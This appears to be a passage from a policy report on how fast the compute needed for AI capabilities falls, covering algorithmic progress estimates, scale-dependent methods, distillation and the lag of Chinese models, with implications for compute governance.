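| Source | Evidence | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2024 paper | Equation; pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Equation; 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho and colleagues | Least compute for a fixed capability | 10 | 2–400 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Equation; METR time horizons | 3.5 | 2–37 |
| MIRI | Least compute for a fixed score, 2023–2025 | 16 (median) or 60 (weighted mean) | 2–200, around an overall guess of 20 |
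| Mertens and colleagues | Equation; 809 models, 2022–2025 | 3.5 | not given as a yearly rate |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of running open models | 3 | not given here |
| Anson Ho's 2026 judgement | All training, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because some are 95% intervals from a statistical fit, MIRI's and Ho's 2026 ranges are 80% intervals based on judgement, and the range of 2 to 400 is the spread of results.

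### Why the estimates differ

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the contribution of better methods to the most capable models. Measuring it requires estimating how well an older method would have done with today's compute. Usually nobody has tested this, because no company wants to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an outdated method.

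Catch-up could well be faster. Once a company has shown that something is possible, others know that it is worth attempting, may learn how the company did it, and can use the model's outputs as training data. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because they wanted to know how capability depends on the compute in a model's own training run. MIRI's analysis keeps them in, on the grounds that developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones. (Including them made little difference to the estimate by Ho and colleagues, which went from 6 to 5, though nobody outside the companies knows for certain which models are distilled.)

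Catch-up progress is the relevant measure for a government trying to keep an existing capability out of reach, and it should include every shortcut a follower can use. Frontier progress matters more for predicting when a capability will first appear. Using the 2024 figure of 3 to predict how fast dangerous capabilities will spread therefore confuses the two kinds of progress and also applies a figure from one period to another.

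**Post-training** accounts for another part of the gap. The 2024 paper leaves out the stages that now follow pre-training, including the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason at length before answering. Ho's 2026 essay cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as a roughly tenfold increase in compute would have. But companies publish little about how much compute they use for post-training, and a researcher who counts the higher scores but not the compute behind them will overestimate efficiency. MIRI's figures have this weakness, although the analysis assumes that post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for most of the models, with Grok 4 as an exception.

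Reasoning also moves some of the compute from training to inference. In MIRI's comparison, the newer Qwen model produced about seven times as many tokens as the older one to answer the same set of tests. A rule based only on training compute would treat the newer model as much smaller, but the extra tokens offset part of the reduction in training compute.

Better data also shows up in these estimates as better algorithms. Ho's 2026 essay explains why he suspects that data is responsible for much of the gain. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 came out almost six years apart, so a rate of 10 a year would mean that the later model's methods were a million times more efficient. Yet the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. What has changed a great deal is the training material. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, and they now use heavily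 processed text, examples written by paid experts, and synthetic data from other models. (Another possible explanation is that some methods save more compute at larger scales, which researchers have studied in controlled experiments.)

Nanochat, a small language model project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this 600-fold fall might consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering that makes fuller use of the chips, and 8 from better data. GPT-2's training data came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat's is a carefully selected collection of educational text. Only the better algorithms and data reduce the number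 of FLOP needed, together by a factor of 40 over the seven years, or about 1.7 a year. The algorithms alone would give less than 1.3 a year. The four factors are rough guesses that fit the total, and gains at this small scale may not match those for larger models.

Savings from algorithms or data both reduce the compute needed, so their source doesn't matter for premise 2. It matters for premise 3 because anyone can use a published algorithm, but a company that has paid experts to write training examples can keep them to itself.

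Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks, so that scores rise faster than useful ability. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which major companies report results with those on which they don't. Models' measured capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group. That equals only a few months of progress, since the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large. The test can't rule out tuning that affects both groups, but it suggests that tuning explains only a small part of the measured gains.

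Finally, the results depend on which models a researcher includes. The regression tables that Mertens and colleagues published give a shared gain of 7.5-fold over the period for all 809 models. The same calculation for the 122 models from major developers gives about 2.2-fold, which is statistically hard to distinguish from no gain. Splitting those 122 at the median compute gives about 1.7-fold for the smaller models and about 50-fold for the larger ones. With only 61 models in each half, this isn't good evidence that large models really improved thirty times as much, but such wide variation is a reason to distrust any single figure.

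### Better methods and bigger budgets go together

A larger sample wouldn't fix the problem that Whitfill (2025) describes in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The 2024 paper treats every developer as having equally good methods at any given time, but some are ahead of others, and a developer's methods affect how much compute and data it chooses to use.

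To keep the mathematics simple, Whitfill looks only at data. Suppose that the true relationship is:

ln(loss) = ln B − β × ln D − β_year × t − β × ε

D is the amount of training data, t is time in years, and ε is how much better a developer's methods are than the trend for that year. The rate of progress is β_year / β. Researchers can observe loss, data and time but not ε, so its effect shows up in other terms of the fitted equation.

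If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the equation attributes some of the effect of their methods to data, making the estimate of β too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. This could easily happen, because a company with a strong engineering team may be good at both developing methods and using large datasets. The opposite bias is also possible. Whitfill imagines that Anthropic has much better methods than xAI and can release the leading model with a modest amount of data. Anthropic then has little reason to use more, while xAI needs a huge amount to compete. Across such companies, larger datasets go with weaker methods, so the equation underestimates the effect of data and attributes too much to the passage of time.

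Whitfill simulated how large the error could be, using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper and a true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

He also gives a reason to think the error makes progress look too fast. In experiments that hold methods fixed, β is about 0.37, while the 2024 paper's estimate was about 0.04. Dividing by a β that is nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. That ratio applies to the logarithmic growth rate, so if it held for the whole estimate, a factor of 3 a year would shrink to about 1.13, or 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to the scale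 of the models in its data. Still, Ho concedes in his 2026 essay that the criticism is potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own work.

The newer methods avoid parts of this problem. Ho and colleagues estimate the effect of compute within families of models that use the same methods, which removes the correlation at that step but leaves only twelve models. Tracing the least compute doesn't require estimating β, but it has a selection problem because each line often starts with a company that used unusually large amounts of compute.

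### What the uncertainty means for governments

A rate as low as 13% a year is hard to reconcile with individual cases. Ho's essay compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. Both took about the same training compute, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho estimates from this that efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. The breakdown for nanochat implies a factor of about 1.7. Neither case depends on the equation that Whitfill criticises. Premise 2 is therefore well supported as a claim about direction. The compute needed for a given capability is falling, probably by at least half every year or so.

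The speed is much less certain. Ho's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though by his own account these numbers are rough. For catch-up progress since 2023, something near 10 seems easier to defend than either end of the published range. The estimates near 3 mostly leave out post-training or describe what developers gained on average, while the estimate of 60 depends heavily on a single score on one index.

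The compute needed for a given capability falls a thousandfold in ten years if efficiency improves by a factor of 2 a year, in three years at a factor of 10, and in less than two at a factor of 50. Depending on the rate, a legislature that spends two years passing a law could still have most of its leverage over that capability, or almost none. Barnett, who cites a range of 3 to 60, thinks compute governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

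More data of the same kind may not narrow the range much. Tadepalli, who studies whether AI research could accelerate itself once AI systems do more of it, finds that the rate of efficiency progress adds more uncertainty to his forecast than all his other inputs combined. He considers better measurement of that rate the most valuable next step. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers choose the compute and the methods, so that neither depends on a company's decisions about what to build.

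## Whether small developers share in the efficiency gains

The argument for acting early depends on the assumption that better methods reach developers with few chips and help them about as much as they help everyone else. Most of the equations in the last section depend on the same assumption. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their main estimate does too, and they left testing it to future work.

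Small developers may not share fully in the efficiency gains, because some methods are scale-dependent innovations, whose benefit grows with the amount of compute. If most progress has come from these, small developers have gained less than the published rates suggest. Researchers can test for scale dependence by training models with old and new methods at several sizes and comparing the results, which also avoids guessing what companies did in private.

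### Swapping new components for old ones

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The figure is based on Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of roughly threefold progress a year.

The researchers started with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a model to see how much it contributes. They used a tiny Transformer with 3.6 million weights. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the neural network design that nearly all language models now use. For each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

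No single change doubled efficiency. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal values in a manageable range. A better optimiser (the rule for adjusting weights during training) gave a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17.

The gains also overlapped. Reverting four components at once made the model only 1.33 times less efficient, compared with the 3.55 times expected if their effects multiplied. Gundlach and colleagues then compared the full modern Transformer with an LSTM, a type of network language researchers commonly used before 2017. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

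Some improvements were hard to test in such a small model, so they took estimates from other papers: a factor of 2 for "mixture of experts" designs (which use only part of the network for each token), up to 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The combined gain came to a factor of about 76, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### An advantage that grows with scale

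Gundlach and colleagues next trained Transformers and LSTMs at many sizes and fitted a curve to each:

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−a)

C is training compute, 1.9 is the lowest possible loss on their data, and a is how quickly loss falls as compute grows. The exponent a was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss of 4.4. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

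They also trained a "retro" Transformer without the main improvements made after 2017. Its exponent was 0.089, nearly the same as the modern version's, so those improvements seem to help about equally at every scale.

The second scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. An influential 2020 paper (Kaplan and colleagues) advised putting most extra compute into larger models. In 2022 the "Chinchilla" paper found that model size and data should grow together. Following the older advice wastes little compute in small runs but increasingly more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this effect from published scaling laws, without training any models. They had to assume that developers followed the 2020 advice, and for many models nobody knows whether they did.

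They then extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training compute in 2023. At that scale, replacing LSTMs with Transformers gives a factor of 352, rebalancing model and data gives 3.7, and everything else gives 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. That total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000.

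At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same innovations improve efficiency by a factor of only about 20. Under Moore's law, hardware would have improved by a factor of about 32 over ten years. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained far more from better algorithms than small ones.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights. Training takes roughly six FLOP per weight per token, so at 40 tokens per weight the run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 figure is 65,000 times larger, and the Grok 4 run was 2.5 billion times larger. In an essay for Epoch AI about an earlier version of the paper, Ho calls this kind of extrapolation heroic and points out that the degree of scale dependence could change with scale.

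Small errors in the exponents also have a large effect over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the total throughout that range, so the finding that they dominate is more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

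The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings could narrow the gap. On the other hand, they may have understated scale dependence by assuming a constant 2× gain for mixture-of-experts designs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found gains of 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the gain grew with compute.

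The largest omission is data, which the experiments held fixed. Patel and Han (2026) partly filled this gap in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model-building recipe and one public text collection. They trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Changing both together improved it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total.

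These were gains in small runs from data that anyone can download, so small developers clearly share in some of the progress. Better data might help them more than it helps the leaders. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has too little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can absorb almost any text but performs worse if heavy filtering leaves too little of it. They haven't tested this at larger scales. They also argue that the main benefit of better model designs was to make huge training runs possible, by preventing failures that don't arise in small ones. Measuring efficiency at 10¹⁹ FLOP would miss that benefit.

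Post-training is harder to assess. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning works better in large models, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reinforce the success. But no one has measured how the efficiency gain changes with scale, and Forethought calls the matter deeply uncertain.

### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, 2025) sort innovations in a similar way. They call an advance "compute-independent" if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and "compute-dependent" if it gives little benefit, or does harm, until a developer uses a lot of compute. From published results, they estimate efficiency gains of 20 to 50 times for the Transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture of experts, both compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances they studied each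 gave a gain of less than 2 times.

To check the classification, they trained small versions of GPT-2 at two sizes and counted how many training steps each variant needed to match the unmodified model. A figure above 1 means that the variant was more efficient:

| Change to the model | About 50 million weights | About 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
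| Both of these plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues classed the first two changes and FlashAttention as compute-independent, and the last two as compute-dependent. They think the results confirm this classification because the compute-independent changes helped at both model sizes, while the compute-dependent ones harmed the smaller model but did almost no harm to the larger one.

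This is weak evidence. Multi-query attention is meant to make inference more efficient, and in its original tests it made one part of a model generate text about 12 times faster. Nobody expected it to speed up training, so a test of training efficiency can't show whether its real benefit depends on scale. Sparse attention reduces the computation in each step when a model reads very long texts, but the experiment treated every step as requiring the same amount of computation. The published losses are also hard to reconcile with the efficiency figures, because at the larger size both methods reached a lower loss than the unmodified model but had efficiency scores below 1. The gains from the supposedly compute-independent methods also shrank noticeably when the model only doubled in size.

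The experiments didn't cover the Transformer or mixture of experts, which have the largest estimated gains. The comparison by Gundlach and colleagues is much better evidence about the Transformer, and it only partly supports the classification. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, but it was already about eightfold in runs of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP, which a single H100 can finish in seconds.

Sanderson and colleagues also discuss DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained in 2.8 million chip-hours despite US export controls. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million chip-hours and performed about as well or worse. DeepSeek-V3 relied heavily on mixture of experts, a compute-dependent method, so a developer can benefit from such methods without the world's largest cluster. But DeepSeek was not a small developer, and one with sixteen chips would need about 20 years to complete 2.8 million chip-hours.

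### What a small developer gains

The experimental runs used far less compute than would worry a government. Sixteen H100s, the limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, can perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. That is 15 times the compute at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold total gain. If their curves hold, the owner of those chips gets a very large benefit from the Transformer. A company with 500 times as much compute gets a benefit about 11 times larger, which widens its lead even though the smaller developer also gains.

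For a government that wants to keep a fixed capability out of reach, it matters more that an invention reduces the compute needed for an existing capability only once. When the Transformer appeared, the compute needed to match the best LSTM fell. Companies then trained ever larger Transformers, and the measured advantage over LSTMs grew every year, even if nobody invented anything new.

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate how measured efficiency gains depend on the baseline, using a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use more compute each year. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency seems to improve by 63% a year. Compared with ordinary Transformers, they are always twice as efficient, so the rate of improvement is zero. A follower who wants to match last year's leading model already uses a Transformer, so the comparison with LSTMs doesn't show how fast the follower will catch up.

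Compute requirements have still kept falling. The newer Qwen model in the last section used an eleventh of the older one's training compute, and both were Transformers. Better data, post-training and copying from stronger models probably explain more of that drop than new designs do. Ho's essay also notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

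Scale dependence is therefore a good reason to distrust forecasts that apply to small developers a rate of efficiency gain measured at frontier scale against old methods. It is a much weaker objection to estimates of catch-up progress, which count the whole fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, whatever its cause.

Forethought used an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to estimate how much slower progress looks when compute stays fixed. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months if compute grew as it did historically, but only about every 13 months if compute stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the gain at constant compute came from the one-time switch to Transformers. At the slower rate, which is a factor of 1.9 a year, it would take 9.7 years before 16 H100s could train, in a year, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today.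 It would take 5.7 years if efficiency tripled every year, and almost 14 at Patel and Han's rate of 1.57 times a year.

Governments shouldn't plan on having that long, because both rates leave out post-training and copying, and they come from runs at least 20,000 times smaller than a year's work on 16 H100s. The rates do suggest that controls on compute would last years longer than the usual figure implies if small developers had to rely only on public methods and data for pre-training. Fogelson and colleagues point out that this would still be only a delay unless shared progress stopped altogether.

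### Whether limiting compute would slow the research itself

Researchers need compute for experiments, so a government that restricts chips might also slow the discovery of better methods and thus keep its leverage longer. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), who worked on the study with Sanderson, makes a similar argument. He writes that the largest advances have needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate, and he expects export controls to slow the discovery of such advances but not to stop progress.

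The Transformer is an awkward example for this view because it suggests that a method can be most valuable at enormous scale and still take little compute to discover. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 at 40% utilisation could do in 28 hours. The original researchers used a machine with eight much older chips.

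Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier models in each series. He chose these models because they were among the best open models of their time and their developers had published detailed accounts of the training. For each innovation, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total FLOP used in the experiments and the combined speed of the chips.

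Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of FLOP, often because they did mathematically identical calculations faster and could be tested without a full training run. Some of these still required a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, a technique for training across many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under different limits. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of 8 H100s on available hardware. He concludes that only very tight caps would slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival states, which probably already have enough chips for this kind of research. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s is looser than the 8-H100 cap, so about half or more of the innovations would have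 been possible under it.

The amounts are rising, however. Among innovations that used a significant number of FLOP, the total grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and the amount of hardware by a factor of 2.1. Computation per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips don't explain the increase. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will use about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would need five years to perform that many FLOP. Caps well below the size of a frontier training run could therefore slow research more in future than they would have in the past, provided that researchers need this much compute and aren't using it simply because they have it.

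Barnett's count could understate or overstate how much compute research needs. It leaves out failed experiments, later work to confirm that a method holds up at scale, innovations that companies kept secret, and everything in post-training. These omissions make research appear to need less compute than it does. But researchers under a cap could also design smaller experiments, abandon unpromising ones sooner, or run the same chips for longer. The count doesn't measure how much they would save, because it covers research done when compute was plentiful.

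Confirming that a method works at scale is probably the most serious obstacle for researchers with little compute. Gundlach and colleagues warn that scale-dependent innovations may look unimpressive in small tests, so researchers who can't run large ones may discard them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a partial solution, in which the developer tests every proposed change to pre-training on a "ladder" of increasingly large models. At each size, the developer calculates how many times more compute the old method would need to reach the same loss. If this ratio rises with model size, the developer has reason to expect a larger gain in the full training run, without doing a full run for every idea. Josephson replies to this kind of argument that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. A strict cap would rule those out, although a researcher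 could still look for a trend across smaller models and accept more uncertainty.

Past innovations may also be a poor guide to what researchers would discover under a cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that methods have favoured large scale because developers were scaling up and looked for methods that suited large runs. Under a lasting limit on compute, they might look for ways to get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Barnett also thinks this is plausible. A cap would still prevent large training runs, but it could encourage the methods that small developers find most useful.

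## How followers reach capabilities with less compute than leaders

A developer that wants to match an existing model can save compute in ways that experiments comparing old and new methods don't measure. It can copy what the leader has already worked out, or train on the answers of the leader's model. If someone has published the weights of a good enough model, the developer doesn't need to train one.

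Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how much such savings could help companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. Savings that leaders also have don't narrow that gap, but they still help a follower that only wants to reach a fixed capability.

### What the second developer does not have to pay for

AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, many of which fail. A follower that knows roughly what worked can skip some of the failed ones. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, several companies produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI describes a small team of academics who came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite having little public information about it.

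Developers often publish their methods, so followers don't have to reconstruct them. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan gives the example of DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a design that reduces the computation and memory a model needs. Another Chinese company, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), has adopted it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) credits this openness with faster progress among Chinese developers.

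But leaders can read the same papers, and they hire researchers from smaller companies. Followers also still do their own research, even when they copy methods. Zhipu AI and MiniMax, for example, use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copied methods favour followers enough to close a tenfold gap.

Training materials also get cheaper with time. Leading companies pay a premium for new datasets and reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, suppliers often sell the same products to more buyers at far lower prices a few months later. A follower can spend the savings on chips, though nobody seems to have measured how large they are.

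### Learning from a stronger model

Companies often use distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, to make small versions of their own models. The US think tank CNAS (2026) distinguishes this from "adversarial" distillation, in which a developer copies a competitor's model without permission.

Distillation saves compute mainly by replacing some reinforcement learning. A model that learns by trial and error may attempt a hard problem many times before it succeeds and learns little from the failed attempts, whereas a worked solution gives it something to imitate at every step. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, US companies now use more than half of their computing resources for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower that copies the results avoids some of that computation.

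DeepSeek tried this with its own reasoning model, R1, whose outputs it used to train several sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5. Epoch AI compares their scores on two sets of mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and one of difficult science questions (GPQA):

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
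| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The models distilled from R1 kept most of its ability on the easier mathematics test, even at small sizes, but lost much more on the harder tests. Epoch AI would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than the original could keep the same broad range of capabilities.

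Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens of its output. At six FLOP per weight per token, one pass through those tokens with the 32-billion-weight model takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, could do this in a day and a half. A follower's own compute can be this low because it builds on Qwen2.5 and R1, and the figure excludes the compute that Alibaba and DeepSeek had already used to train them.

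Distillation saves less compute for a developer that wants a model with broad capabilities. The Allen Institute for AI used distillation in training Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Other techniques contributed, so Epoch AI treats the factor of 6 as an upper limit on the savings from distillation. Overall, it guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold but doesn't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

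Followers still need chips to distil. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a student model's capabilities depend partly on the compute available to train it and on how many of the teacher's outputs the developer can collect. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, says that a student much smaller than its teacher benefits less, so restricting a company's chips also limits what it can gain from distillation.

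### Why copying does not carry a follower past its teacher

A student model learns to produce the responses its teacher would have given, so a student that improves only by imitation has no examples from which to learn tasks the teacher can't do. The follower also has to wait for the teacher's release, collect data and then train. Epoch AI points out that a three-month training run gives the leader three more months to improve. Leaders can also keep their best models private.

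Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites Chinese press reports that he thought distillation could keep narrowing the gap but would make it hard to surpass the leader. (Another report attributed the ban to fear of the White House.)

A follower can still overtake its teacher by adding its own improvements. Copying the basics leaves it more compute for original research, and once it has caught up, a small improvement may be enough. According to an article in War on the Rocks, R1's efficiency came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning, and distillation explains less of Chinese progress than many people in Washington think. Epoch AI agrees that a company probably needs to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning to develop reasoning across many kinds of task.

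### What DeepSeek's low costs showed

DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, in December 2024 and R1, built from V3, a month later. Training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. This matches AI CERTs' figure for the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and speculates that o1 took perhaps 4 × 10²⁵. Investors were alarmed that a little-known Chinese company could compete so cheaply, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

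The $5.6 million is roughly what it would cost to rent chips for one successful run. It leaves out data collection, earlier experiments and building a data centre. DeepSeek's parent company, the trading firm High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips by mid-2022 and spent about $180 million on two data centres, according to Financial Times reporting cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. A newcomer with only $5.6 million probably couldn't have developed V3.

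Many people concluded that US chip controls had failed, including Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which wanted to sell more chips to China. *There Can Be No Winners in a US-China AI Arms Race* (Graylin and Triolo, 2025) argued that the gap between the best US and Chinese models had effectively closed and that the controls had encouraged China to become self-reliant.

The competing interpretation was that costs had fallen about in line with the existing trend. Heim and Pilz had already predicted that many groups with fewer resources would usually be able to reproduce a leader's new capability within a short time. V3 fits this account well. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and V3 came out 21 months later. If efficiency improves threefold a year, matching GPT-4 by then should have taken about a seventh as much compute, or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek used about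 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3, which was a better model than GPT-4.

R1 is harder to explain by the general trend. Even if compute requirements fall tenfold a year, they should have fallen only about twofold in the four months between OpenAI's preview of o1 and the release of R1. But the tenfold difference between the two models depends on a guess about o1, and DeepSeek had the advantage of knowing that reasoning models worked.

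DeepSeek's engineering also deserves credit. A CSIS study reported by Fortune (2025) found that US companies had independently discovered some of its improvements, while others were "genuinely new". The trend makes one cheap model weak evidence that chip controls failed, but it doesn't show that the controls achieved much.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that comparing individual models is the wrong test. A country with ten times as much compute can run many more copies of an equally good model, much as an employer with more money can hire more workers.

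Later Chinese models have stayed close to the frontier without taking a lasting lead. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek's V4, previewed in April 2026, has a version with 1.6 trillion weights but, by the company's own account, falls short of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index. Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reports that it had dropped to ninth by mid-September because US companies had released better models. The White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips rented in Thailand. If so, the most successful Chinese model of the summer still depended on hardware that the controls are supposed to restrict.

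### How far behind the followers are

Researchers can measure a lag by counting the months between a US model first reaching a certain score and a Chinese model matching it. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, calculates a gap of 4.4 months from METR's time horizons, but it campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute puts the leading Chinese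 open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

Open-weight models have a shorter estimated lag than Chinese models, even though most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The estimates differ because they use different benchmarks and because the seven-month figure for Chinese models is an average since 2023, which includes older and longer gaps.

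All these estimates depend on when companies release their models. ChinaTalk's analysis adds about two months to the US lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. If followers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, the true lag is even longer.

A gap in scores is even harder to interpret than a gap in months. The Next Web (2026) reports a US lead of less than 3%, based on scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point difference means people would prefer the US model about 56% of the time. That is a small advantage with typical users, but it doesn't show whether the weaker model can do a particular dangerous task.

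A government can use the lag to estimate how long only the leaders will have a new capability. The US government restricted the deployment of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, because of its hacking abilities. IFP expects Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy an equally capable model by the end of 2026, and estimates that this leaves the US about four months to strengthen its defences.

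### How much of the catching up is due to distillation

IFP has also estimated how far behind Chinese companies would be if they couldn't distil. According to ChinaTalk, it started from an estimate that the top US companies have 16 times as much compute, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. IFP then estimated that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months, which 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes as equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

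These numbers fit the formula for the delay from a cut in compute, with r as the leader's compute advantage and G as the yearly growth factor of both sides' effective compute:

lead in years = ln r ÷ ln G

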